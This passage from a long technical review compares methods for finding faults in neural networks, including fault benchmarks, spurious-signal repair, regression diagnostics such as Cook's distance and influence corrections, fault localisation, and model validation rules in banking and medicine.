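| The faulty code matches the original report | 161 (53%) |
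| The fix matches the one in the report | 222 (73%) |
| The training data match those in the report | 219 (72%) |
| The training data are realistic | 130 (43%) |
| All four | 47 (15%) |

In one case, a developer asked on Stack Overflow why a model that predicts toxicity never gave negative values. The benchmark's creators did not have the original data, so they arranged the target values printed in the question in eight columns and trained on those. The model therefore no longer had anything to do with the original task. Jahangirova and colleagues analysed 36 faults in the collection built to test DeepFD, and only two met all four conditions.

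They then tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. For array-shape errors, they dropped the conditions on training data because the data matter less. Some attempts failed because of outdated software, and others because the published fix brought no significant improvement.

About 84% of the faults came from Stack Overflow, where posts often leave out the data or part of the code. Public code repositories help little, because developers usually upload a model only once it works. Four of the five collections came from teams testing their own tools, who could have unintentionally favoured faults that suited those tools.

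Jahangirova and colleagues suggest recording developers while they build models, which would capture faults that never reach a forum or repository. Each record would need the faulty code, the original data, the developer's fix and a copy of the software environment, and such studies would be expensive. Planted faults remain useful in the meantime because researchers can put them into any network. But current planting tools could fully reproduce only 20% of the 305 faults, partly because they make one change at a time, while 38% of the real faults combined several.

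Natural spurious signals are easier to find in text. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies in which people used explanations to correct language-processing models. Ten of the studies used spurious signals that were already in the data. For example, in a popular collection of newsgroup posts, some punctuation marks are more common in one topic because of a few writers' habits.

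### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

The true cause of a natural fault isn't known in advance, so the best available check on a diagnosis is to repair the suspected cause and retrain the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an early example from the study that introduced LIME. Crowd workers looked at explanations of ten predictions and marked words that should not have mattered. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the model, which did better on new text after each of three rounds.

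A repair can fail even if the diagnosis is right. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied five repair methods to networks with known spurious signals. In most of their datasets, only 2% of the images in one or both classes broke the link between the signal and the label, which left just eight such training images per group. They measured accuracy in the worst group, where a group is a combination of class and signal. Three of the methods were:

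- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which edits images until the network changes its answer. If an expert says that the true class has not changed, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. Delzer and Bender used an unbiased network in place of the expert.

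| Task and spurious signal | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling faces; strength of a watermark | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

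The first three rows each show one of two versions of the dataset. DFR hardly helped with the squares, although the researchers knew exactly what was wrong. The network had already memorised the 32 images used for the repair, so their loss was close to zero and the last layer had almost nothing to learn from. CFKD was the best of the three methods on squares and faces, but it worsened the result for the worst group in the tissue data. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence against a diagnosis, and another method is worth trying before rejecting the suspected cause.

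Size is a natural signal in the follicle data because follicles tend to be larger at later stages, but it does not define the stage. All three methods helped on these data. But the test set had only about 150 images in four groups, so a few images could change the result considerably.

Judging a repair also requires enough examples that break the pattern. Before repair, the squares network was right on 97.5% of the ordinary validation images but only 51.1% of those in a balanced test set. The validation data had just two images in each rare group, which made it hard even to choose good settings for the repair.

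Most of the repair methods require knowing which images contain the signal. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images with SpRAy, which clusters saliency maps, but got no usable groups for four of their nine dataset versions. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so they picked clusters by eye, already knowing what they were looking for. In the tissue data, SpRAy instead grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear only on healthy tissue. The network could have been using that bar too, but finding it counts as a miss in a test that scores only the planted signal.

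*Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) concludes that existing explanations offer no direct way to fix an error. It proposes having an expert annotate a small set of examples with the right answers and the features that should matter, then updating the network to match the annotations.

### Which method finds which fault

The table below combines these results with the planted-fault tests and individual cases described earlier. The figures use different measures, so readers can't use them to rank the methods. "Untested" means none of these studies tried that combination of method and fault, though some combinations are unpromising, such as checking the training code to find wrong labels.

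Slice discovery finds the affected group, but *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that it isn't designed to show which feature the network uses or where that feature is in the image. Researchers use a behavioural test to confirm that a planted signal worked, by adding the signal and watching the output. They judge the other methods in the table against this test, but it requires someone to think of the signal first.

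| Fault | Code checks | Slice discovery | Behavioural tests | Influence estimates | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent fault in training code | torchtest2: 78% of planted faults, 3 of 9 real ones | Untested | Fuzzing found one planted numerical fault | Untested | Untested |
| Wrong labels | Untested | Domino: Precision@10 of 0.58–0.90 | Untested | TracIn: over 80% within the top fifth of images | Maps hardly change |
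| Visible spurious signal | Untested | Domino: Precision@10 of 0.45–0.60 | Reveal it if the tester tries the signal | Respond to it; uninformed users did not reject the network | Highlight it, often in sound networks too; uninformed users did not reject the network |
| Blurred background | Untested | Untested | Reveal it if the tester tries blurring | Respond to it if the test image is blurred | Unreliable |
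| Rare group in training data | Untested | Domino: Precision@10 of 0.39–0.60 | Untested | InfEmbed: Precision@10 of 0.57–0.65 | Untested |
| Layers reset to random values | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Gradient maps change; Guided Backprop hardly does |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Untested | Spotlight found Spanish reviews in one case | Untested | Found four decisive patient records in one planted case | Maps look similar, but pixel rankings differ |

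## How do these methods compare with statistical model diagnostics?

Statisticians were diagnosing regression models long before neural networks became common. For some of their diagnostics, they can calculate how often the test would wrongly flag a sound model, without planting any faults. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, ŷ = xᵀβ, and chooses the coefficients β that minimise the sum of squared errors. If there are more examples than coefficients and no feature is a weighted sum of the others, there is exactly one best β, and most of the diagnostics below rely on this.

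### Residuals, leverage and Cook's distance

A residual is the actual value minus the prediction, e = y − ŷ. If the model has the right form, a plot of the residuals against any feature should look random. In an example from NIST, the US standards agency, a quadratic fit leaves a strong cyclic pattern in the residuals, and their range is about fifty times as wide as the range from a more flexible fit.

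A small residual can also mean that an example has pulled the fit towards itself. Leverage measures this pull:

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

X is the table of all the examples' features, and hᵢ is how far the prediction for example i rises when its own y rises by 1. Leverage doesn't depend on y, and the leverages of all n examples add up to the number of coefficients, p. Cook's distance combines an example's leverage with its residual:

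Dᵢ = eᵢ² / (p s²) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)², where s² = Σe² / (n − p)

This equals the sum of the squared changes in all n predictions when example i is deleted, divided by p s².

OnlineStatBook, an online textbook, fits a line to five points. Its printed leverages add up to only 1.80 instead of 2, so the table uses values from the formula:

| Point | x | y | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
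| A | 1 | 2 | −0.80 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −0.49 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 1.12 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| E | 8 | 7 | −0.64 | 0.86 | 8.86 |

Point E has the second-smallest residual but by far the largest Cook's distance. Deleting it raises the slope of the line from 0.69 to 1.40.

Some of the usual thresholds have a known false alarm rate. The deleted studentized residual divides the residual eᵢ by an estimate of its standard deviation computed without example i. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, this ratio follows a t distribution, so in a large sample about 5% of sound examples fall outside ±2. Other thresholds are only conventions. Pomona College's *Leverage Points and Residuals* (2013) calls a leverage extreme if it is above 2p/n (twice the average) and a Cook's distance extreme if it is at least 1. In the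 fit to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the 10 has a Cook's distance of 0.96, so this rule doesn't flag it, but another common rule does, because its threshold is the median of an F distribution (here 0.59).

### Tests of the whole model

If the data include repeated measurements at the same x, their spread measures the noise that no model of x could remove. The lack-of-fit F test computes a ratio that compares the model's remaining error with this noise. The ratio should be near 1 for a model of the right form, but it is about 215 in a worked example from NIST. The test detects a misfit but doesn't locate it or, as NIST points out, show how to improve the model. Two patients never have identical X-rays, so the test can't be applied directly to an image classifier. For data without repeats, NIST suggests grouping near neighbours, much as slice discovery groups similar embeddings.

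With enough data, conventional residual tests also reject models whose faults are too small to matter. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* reports an experiment in which this happened. It recommends a lineup, which places the real residual plot among plots that show what a correct model would produce, and a viewer picks the odd one out. With 19 of these other plots, the chance of picking the real one by luck is 1 in 20.

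For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the usual check is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the patients who get a score of p, a share p have the disease:

P(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p

A classifier can be calibrated without being right about each patient. For example, one that gives everyone the average pneumonia rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying who is more likely to have pneumonia. A goodness-of-fit test checks the stronger condition that f(x) equals the true probability for every x.

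### Slices and patterns in residuals

Slice discovery resembles a search for patterns in residuals, but it usually ranks groups by error rate or loss, which ignores the residual's sign. The sign can separate a fault from a hard problem. Suppose the tag-reading classifier, at a new hospital, gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.3, and 300 of them have pneumonia:

| Group | Patients | With pneumonia | Average residual | Average cross-entropy |
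|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag visible | 500 | 75 (15%) | −0.15 | 0.48 |
| No tag | 500 | 225 (45%) | +0.15 | 0.74 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 0 | 0.61 |

The scores are calibrated overall but too high for patients with a tag and too low for those without one. By contrast, if half the patients in a group have pneumonia and every score is 0.5, the group's average cross-entropy is 0.69. Slice discovery might report this group, although its average residual is zero and the X-rays may contain nothing that would allow a better score.

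Multicalibration extends calibration to many groups at once. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) connects it to the search for high losses. A classifier's output of 0.3 implies an expected cross-entropy of 0.61. If a second program can predict the actual losses better than these implied values do, as it could here by looking for the tag, the classifier is miscalibrated on some group. This correspondence appeared in experiments on several kinds of model, including small neural networks.

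Multicalibration usually needs a list of groups, which has the same weakness as a list of attributes for slicing. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) instead looks for groups that the model has implicitly learned. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no explicit list of protected groups and is part of hundreds of production models at Meta. The method corrects the model's scores, which may remove the errors without revealing their cause. Miscalibration within groups is also difficult to measure, because small groups have noisy averages. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that metrics that don't adjust for this are mostly noise.

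In regression, residuals on the training data are informative because a model with few coefficients can't fit every example. But a network that has memorised its training labels, as Garima and colleagues' network did, has almost no pattern left in its training residuals, so residual diagnostics need held-out data.

*Generalized Neural Distributional Regression* (2026) takes this approach for networks that predict a whole distribution rather than a single number. For each held-out case, it calculates the predicted probability of a value no higher than the one observed. It then converts that probability to a residual, which is the point on the standard normal curve with the same probability below it. If a network predicts a normal distribution for a hospital stay, with a mean of 5 days and a standard deviation of 2, and the patient stays 9 days, the probability is 0.977 and the residual is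 2. If the predicted distributions are correct, the residuals follow the standard normal curve, however many parameters the network has. The paper measures departures from this curve with the Anderson–Darling statistic, to detect misfit in the extremes. It rejects the classical scores that penalise a model for each parameter, because the number of weights in a deep network is a poor measure of its complexity.

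### Influence functions and the leverage correction

Influence functions are closely related to Cook's distance. In linear regression, an example's self-influence is proportional to its squared residual times its leverage, h. Cook's distance also divides by (1 − h)² to account for the effect of actually deleting the example.

In the four-number fit, the influence formula estimated a change of −1.5 from removing the 10, but the true change is −2. Each number has a leverage of 1/4, so deleting one leaves three-quarters of the curvature. Dividing −1.5 by 1 − 1/4 accounts for this and gives exactly −2.

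The same correction gives the exact effect of deleting one example from any least-squares fit with a unique solution. The uncorrected formula predicts that deleting point E in the table will raise the slope by 0.10. Dividing by 1 − 0.863 gives the true rise of 0.71. Without the correction, E would look only slightly more influential than A, whose deletion lowers the slope by an estimated 0.07.

Since leverages add up to the number of coefficients, their average is p/n. The correction is therefore negligible for a model with ten coefficients and a million examples, but it can be large when the two numbers are close. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply it to models with many features. For logistic regression, they divide each example's influence by 1 − hᵢ, where

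hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

and H is the Hessian of the summed loss. To estimate the effect of removing a group, they add up the corrected influences. The extra computing time was negligible in their experiments.

They tested this on five two-class tasks, using logistic regression on fixed embeddings of photographs and sounds or on the words in emails. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the estimated changes in predictions and losses with the actual ones. Some removed groups were random, while others contained similar or highly influential examples. The corrected estimates were close to the retraining results in almost every case, although less accurate for sounds. The uncorrected estimates were usually too small.

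Rubinstein and Hopkins plot this gain without giving an average error, but p/n gives a rough idea of how large the correction can be. The cat-versus-dog task had 2,048 features and 9,600 images, so the average leverage was at most 0.21, and an example with that leverage needs a correction of 27%. The spam task had 3,294 features and 4,137 emails, so the average leverage could reach 0.80, which would make the correction about fivefold. Regularisation, the penalty on large coefficients, lowers these figures. The two methods agreed when regularisation was strong or examples greatly outnumbered features.

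The correction can change the ranking of influence estimates as well as their sizes. If all examples have similar leverage, dividing by 1 − h scales all the estimates by a similar amount, which explains why influence estimates often rank removals correctly while underestimating their effects. In the cats-and-dogs task, the uncorrected estimates ranked some groups wrongly because groups chosen in different ways needed different corrections. In another test, the researchers added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data and estimated the effect of removing it. The corrected estimates were much closer to the true effect, which matters to an engineer searching for wrong labels.

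Correcting each example separately still misses part of a group's effect. Removing both 3 and 10 from the four numbers changes the fit by −2.5. The corrected estimates, 0.33 and −2, add up to −1.67. This is closer than the uncorrected −1.25 but still too small, because removing both numbers leaves only half of the curvature. A single Newton step accounts for this by recalculating the curvature with the whole group removed. It is exact for least squares, but it needs a new calculation for every group.

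Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, propose a cheaper remedy, which is to multiply the corrected sum by n/(n − k) when removing k of n examples. This overshoots on four numbers, giving −3.33, but in tests with thousands of examples it was substantially more accurate than the single correction for large random removals. They also proved how the errors grow in logistic regression with normally distributed features. For random removals, the gap between the plain influence estimate and the Newton step exceeds the Newton step's own error by a factor of roughly

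√(k/d) + √(d/k)

where d is the number of features. With 2,000 features and 20 removals, the factor is about 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof requires n to be much larger than both d² and k².

These diagnostics don't carry over simply to a whole deep network. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues used has about 60 times as many parameters as there are images in the public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. If a linear model has enough coefficients to fit any set of labels exactly, every residual e is 0 and every leverage h is 1, so the correction e/(1 − h) becomes 0/0. Many sets of coefficients would fit the remaining examples equally well, so "the model without this example" isn't well defined. Damping makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on how much damping the engineer chooses.

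The experiments with the leverage correction avoided this by training only a regularised logistic regression, which has a single solution. For networks, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that a local minimum lies near the Newton step under certain conditions, but they don't prove that training would find it. A leverage correction also can't remove the disagreement with retraining that Bae and colleagues traced to the starting point and unfinished training.

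### Saliency maps and coefficients

A regression coefficient is the change in the prediction when one feature rises by 1 and the others stay the same. A gradient map of a linear model shows exactly these coefficients, but a network's gradient differs from one X-ray to the next.

A coefficient also comes with a standard error, which a saliency map normally lacks. The standard error grows when features overlap, and the variance inflation factor measures by how much:

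VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. Pomona College treats a variance inflation factor above 10 as extreme. At 10, R² is 0.9 and the standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times what it would be without the overlap. In the two-parameter classifier described earlier, the tag and the diseased lungs always occurred together, so R² is 1 and the factor is infinite. Standard regression software would report the problem or drop one of the features. Gradient descent gives no warning, and a saliency map would show whichever solution training reached. An engineer can get a rough substitute for a standard error by training several networks with different seeds and measuring how much their saliency maps vary.

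Sensitivity analysis, which changes an input and records the output, transfers more easily to neural networks because it doesn't need coefficients or a unique solution. A simple example is pasting the tag onto an X-ray and recording the model's output.

### A goodness-of-fit test for any classifier

Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, offer a test that needs only held-out examples and the classifier's probabilities. It works as follows:

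1. For each held-out example, draw an artificial label at random from the probabilities that the classifier gives. If it gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the artificial label is "cat" 70% of the time.
2. On part of the data, train a second classifier, the distinguisher, to tell real labels from artificial ones, given the input.
3. On the rest, measure the distinguisher's AUC.

If the probabilities are right, real and artificial labels follow the same distribution and the AUC should be near 0.5. Suppose a network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time. The artificial labels match its choice in 99% of cases and the real ones in 90%. A distinguisher that checks only for this match has an AUC of 0.545.

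No real classifier is perfect, so the test checks whether the best possible AUC exceeds 0.5 by more than a tolerance δ. This avoids rejecting a model for a trivial misfit only because there are many examples. The user can also report the smallest δ that the test does not reject, which is a lower confidence bound on the misfit. To avoid waste, Chen and Lei split the data into five parts, test on each part with a distinguisher trained on the other four, and average the results.

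The five-part version of the test had a false alarm rate close to the nominal 5% on simulated data with 200 features and a classifier whose probabilities were exactly right. It raised false alarms in 4.8%, 5.2% and 3.6% of simulations with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 examples, respectively. Each rate comes from 500 simulations and has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the results agree with the theory.

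They then trained three classifiers on 10,000 images each of handwritten digits and clothing, and tested them on 60,000 others. A random forest averages many decision trees, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors.

| Classifier | Digits: accuracy | Digits: smallest δ | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 0.15 | 73% | 0.16 |
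| Random forest | 95% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.070 |
| XGBoost | 95% | 0.014 | 87% | 0.021 |

The random forest and XGBoost were equally accurate on digits, but the forest's probabilities were much further from the truth. The comparison may favour XGBoost, because the distinguisher was an XGBoost model too and could miss the same patterns. A weak distinguisher misses real misfits, but it doesn't raise the false alarm rate. None of the three classifiers was a neural network, although the test's assumptions don't exclude them.

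Even a perfect goodness-of-fit test could pass the tag-reading classifier. In the pooled data from the two hospitals, a patient with a tag is more likely to have pneumonia, so the correct probabilities depend on the tag. The test compares the model with the population that supplied the test data, so it can't detect a problem that arises only at another hospital.

Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, use a neural network to test a logistic regression. Classical tests show whether such a model misfits, and theirs also maps where. In simulations, the false alarm rate stayed at its intended level for samples of 20 to 8,873 patients, and the map showed a missing interaction between features, which checks of one feature at a time can't detect. The test took 13 seconds, while the strongest general-purpose alternative took almost ten hours on the same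 data.

### Error rates and benchmarks

Most diagnostics for networks don't have a calculated false alarm rate of this kind. The exceptions are mainly methods that borrow from statistics, such as corrections for the number of slices tested. Benchmark scores don't measure this rate. Domino's Precision@10, for example, measures how well Domino recovered planted slices, not the probability that a sound model would produce a slice as bad as the one an engineer is looking at.

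A p-value gives the probability that a sound model would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the test's assumptions hold. It doesn't show whether the test would detect a particular fault. Statisticians therefore also measure the test's power, usually by simulating data with a known misfit, much like planting a fault to check a debugging method. Chen and Lei report both false alarms and power, as do Ebrahim and colleagues. Studies of saliency maps and influence estimates could do so more often, since the main extra work is training sound networks for comparison.

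The lineup offers one way to do this for saliency maps. An engineer could train 19 networks on X-rays with the tag painted out, compute their maps for one tagged X-ray, and mix in the suspect network's map. A colleague who doesn't know which map is which would then pick the odd one out, with a 5% chance of picking the suspect network's map by luck. Picking it would show that this map differs from the others, and the engineer could then use a behavioural test to check whether the tag changes the diagnosis.

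## How do these methods compare with software testing and formal model validation?

An engineer deciding whether to release a classifier needs diagnostic methods, but she also needs to know which tests to rerun after a change, who should run them, and what result should stop the release. Programmers, bank regulators and medical researchers have each developed routines for answering these questions.

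### Ranking lines of code

In an ordinary program, different inputs run different lines, which helps programmers find faults. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the standard technique, spectrum-based fault localisation. A tool runs a set of tests, records which lines each test runs and whether it passes, and ranks the lines by how suspicious they look. One common score is Ochiai:

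Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the line, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. The score is 1 if every failing test runs the line and no passing test does. Another score, Tarantula, is (f/F) / (f/F + p/P), where P is the total number of passing tests. It compares the share of failing tests that run the line with the share of passing tests that do.

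Suppose a program prepares X-rays for a classifier and corrects inverted images by subtracting each pixel from 255. This is right for 8-bit images, whose values run from 0 to 255, but wrong for 12-bit images, whose values go up to 4,095. Of six tests, the two with inverted 12-bit images fail:

| Step | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
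| Read the file | 2 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Correct inverted images | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Crop the border | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Enlarge small images | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank the faulty step first, although it also ran in a passing test with an 8-bit image. The ranking only shows where to look, and the programmer finds the fault by reading the line and seeing that 255 is the wrong number.

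### Ranking neurons and paths

A neural network runs nearly the same code for every image, so researchers have tried ranking its neurons instead of its lines of code. *DeepFault* (2019) treats an active neuron like a line that a test has run. It counts how often each neuron is active when the network is right and when it is wrong, then uses Ochiai, Tarantula or a third formula to turn these counts into a score. It treats the highest-scoring neurons as badly trained. The result depends on how strongly a neuron must respond to count as active, a threshold that Hashemifar and colleagues call arbitrary.

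One method ranks whole paths through the network, because a problem in one neuron can affect the neurons after it. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to pick out the neurons that matter most in each layer. To assess the suspicious paths, it alters images so that they activate the neurons on a path one after another. Its reported fault detection rate on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs is 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault.

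The path method's rate was only 60.61% when the program altered the images in a simpler way that does not activate the neurons in sequence. The rate seems to depend heavily on how the program alters the images, although the two figures also use different formulas (Tarantula for the higher one and Ochiai for the lower). A high rate doesn't show that the neurons on the path are defective, since adversarial attacks can alter images to fool even a sound network. A more convincing test would damage a few known neurons and check whether the method ranks them first.

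The approach could also miss the fault in the tag-reading classifier. Among the 1,000 pneumonia patients in the earlier example, the classifier missed 40 of the 800 with a visible tag and 140 of the 200 without one. Suppose one neuron is active exactly when the tag is visible. Its Ochiai score on these patients is 40/√(180 × 800) = 0.11, while a neuron that is active for every patient scores 180/√(180 × 1,000) = 0.42. The tag neuron scores low because most of the errors occur when it is inactive. Spectrum-based localisation has a similar problem in ordinary software when the fault is a missing line, because no test can run the missing line.

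Ordinary testing works better on the libraries used to build networks, because these are ordinary programs. In differential testing, a tool runs the same calculation in two ways and reports any mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues describe two examples: DeepREL, which compares library functions that should give the same output, and NablaFuzz, which runs gradient checks on a library's functions.

### Regression tests and retraining

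After changing a program, programmers do regression testing: they rerun old tests to see whether anything that used to work has broken. They can often tell which tests are relevant because a change to an image-cropping step, for example, can only affect code that depends on the cropped image.

Retraining has no such limits, because it can change every parameter. If a repair reduces the classifier's errors on 10,000 X-rays from 360 to 300, it might have corrected 100 diagnoses and introduced 40 new errors. The engineer should therefore compare the two versions patient by patient, especially in important slices of the data.

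Results on a small slice of the data can still be misleading. If 6 diagnoses in a slice go from wrong to right and 14 go from right to wrong, the repair appears harmful. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12% of the time. A new random seed also changes some diagnoses, so retraining on the old data with a few different seeds shows how many changes occur without any repair.

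Retraining a model on test inputs may improve it, but those inputs can no longer serve as tests because the model could have memorised them. This problem affects DeepGini, described by Nguyen and colleagues, which selects the test inputs that a model is least confident about so that developers can retrain on them.

Some methods change the weights directly, which is closer to patching a program. CARE, covered in the same survey, estimates the causal effect of individual neurons, selects those that seem responsible for a failure, and searches for better weights. It made backdoors (hidden triggers planted by an attacker) less effective and reduced violations of safety properties. But changing a neuron can affect any input that activates it, so the engineer would still have to run all her regression tests.

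### Model validation in banks

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. The best-known official text on checking these models is *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. It defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. A sound model can therefore be risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose.

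SR 11-7 divided validation into three main parts:

- *Conceptual soundness*: reviewers assess the model's design and the evidence for its methods and variables.
- *Ongoing monitoring*: the bank checks whether the model still works as its products, customers and markets change. It can also compare the model with alternatives, which the guidance calls benchmarking.
- *Outcomes analysis*: the bank compares the model's predictions with what actually happened. Back-testing does this for a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

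Suppose a network predicts that 100 of a bank's 5,000 loans (2%) will default, while a simpler comparison model predicts 200 (4%). The disagreement gives the bank a reason to investigate before any loan has defaulted. A year later, 190 loans have defaulted. If defaults were independent and the network's 2% were right, the number of defaults would have a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10, so the network's prediction was almost certainly too low. In practice, a recession can cause many defaults at once, so the bank should allow for a wider range. The regulators also warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times, when recent data contain few losses.

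Under SR 11-7, regulators expected banks to set thresholds for acceptable performance in advance, and to adjust or rebuild a model whose results consistently fell outside them. They also expected banks to review each model at least once a year. Validators were generally to be people who had not developed the model, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the work if an independent person reviewed it critically and made further checks. The regulators called this critical review "effective challenge". They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence, since an independent validator who is right may still have no power to change the model.

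### What applies to banks in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the OCC's version the same day. The new guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a neural network that scores loan applications but not to a chatbot or an agent that makes payments. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that it is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices.

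The three parts of validation remain, but the requirements are looser. The timing of reviews now depends on the model, with no annual minimum. The people who challenge a model still need "sufficient independence", but the Federal Reserve now says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises it. The guidance also says that reviewing a model's theoretical construction may be impractical, and suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models instead.

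The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the UK, is more sceptical of interpretability measures. Its *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, covers machine learning and includes independent validation among its five principles. The PRA discussed machine learning models with 21 firms in October 2025. The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), warn that SHAP, LIME and similar techniques are likely to mislead users about which features matter, because the features in real data are usually correlated. In three of the 16 combinations of technique and model compared on one slide, the feature ranked second was really 35th or 36th. The experiments with saliency maps described earlier also support this caution, so a feature ranking alone is weak evidence that a neural network is conceptually sound.

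The PRA also thinks banks monitor these models too rarely. Checks every six months may not be enough for a model that keeps recalibrating itself, and many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has reviewed. The PRA suggests that banks set measurable triggers for a new validation and keep an approved replacement ready in case a model suddenly gets worse.

Since November 2026, US bank examiners have had a separate framework for generative and agentic systems, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC now calls what US law terms artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the technology's sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. The framework includes testing, monitoring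 and independent challenge, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it does not establish supervisory expectations for banks.

### External validation in medicine

Medical researchers use the term external validation for testing a finished model on patients from a hospital or period not used in its development. A random test set from the training hospitals does not count, because it reflects the same equipment, patient population and clinical practices. The Indiana test of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network is a typical example of external validation. The model has to stay unchanged, because adjusting it to the new hospital's data would produce a different model that needs its own test.

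External validation also needs enough patients with the disease. If healthy patients are far more numerous, the standard error of an AUC of A is roughly

√[(2A²/(1 + A) − A²) / n]

where n is the number of patients with the disease. For the AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, which had 39 pneumonia cases, the standard error is about 0.04 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.90. The drop from 0.931 at the training hospitals is therefore hard to explain by chance, but its size is uncertain. Halving the standard error would take about 156 cases.

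The AUC alone doesn't show how useful a model will be at a new hospital. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it at both Mount Sinai and NIH. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, 82% of its flags would be correct. At NIH, where 1.2% of the X-rays had that label, only 10% would be correct. The performance of methods for diagnosing model errors can also depend on the hospital. In the three-site radiograph study, the error detector performed worse in Hanoi.

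The main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024 that covers both regression and machine learning. Researchers who follow it describe how the data used to develop a model differ from the data used to evaluate it, for example in the type of hospital or the definition of the disease. This makes weak validation easier to spot, but the checklist sets no minimum level of performance.

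In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI models as devices. A 2022 change in the law allows it to approve a plan for future changes together with the device itself. In December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommended that such a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. For a retrained X-ray classifier, this is like agreeing on the regression tests and pass marks before anyone sees the new version.

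### Validation and debugging side by side

| | Formal validation | Debugging research |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | People with no stake in the result | Often the people who invented the method |
| What counts as a failure | Thresholds set in advance | Thresholds often set by the study's own team, though JANUS fixes its list of properties before looking at the errors |
| Where the test data come from | Later outcomes or other hospitals | Mostly public datasets, often with planted faults |
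| What happens after release | Continued monitoring | Most studies stop after testing a trained model |
| Which groups get checked | Mainly groups that somebody has named | Slice discovery also searches for unnamed groups |
| How to find the cause | Expert review, with no standard search procedure | Influence estimates, behavioural tests, and repair followed by retraining |

Debugging methods and formal validation can work together. A validator could use slice discovery to find groups that nobody had thought of and pass them to the developers, who would look for the cause of the model's errors. The validator would then set a threshold and test the repaired model on new patients.

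An independent validator may lack the access that some methods require. Influence estimates, for example, need the training data and the model's parameters. The Federal Reserve notes that banks may not receive the code, data or methodology of a model they buy, but it still recommends validating such models. Without that access, a validator can run behavioural tests, search for slices of the data where the model makes many errors, and compare its predictions with outcomes.

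### What researchers study and what developers need

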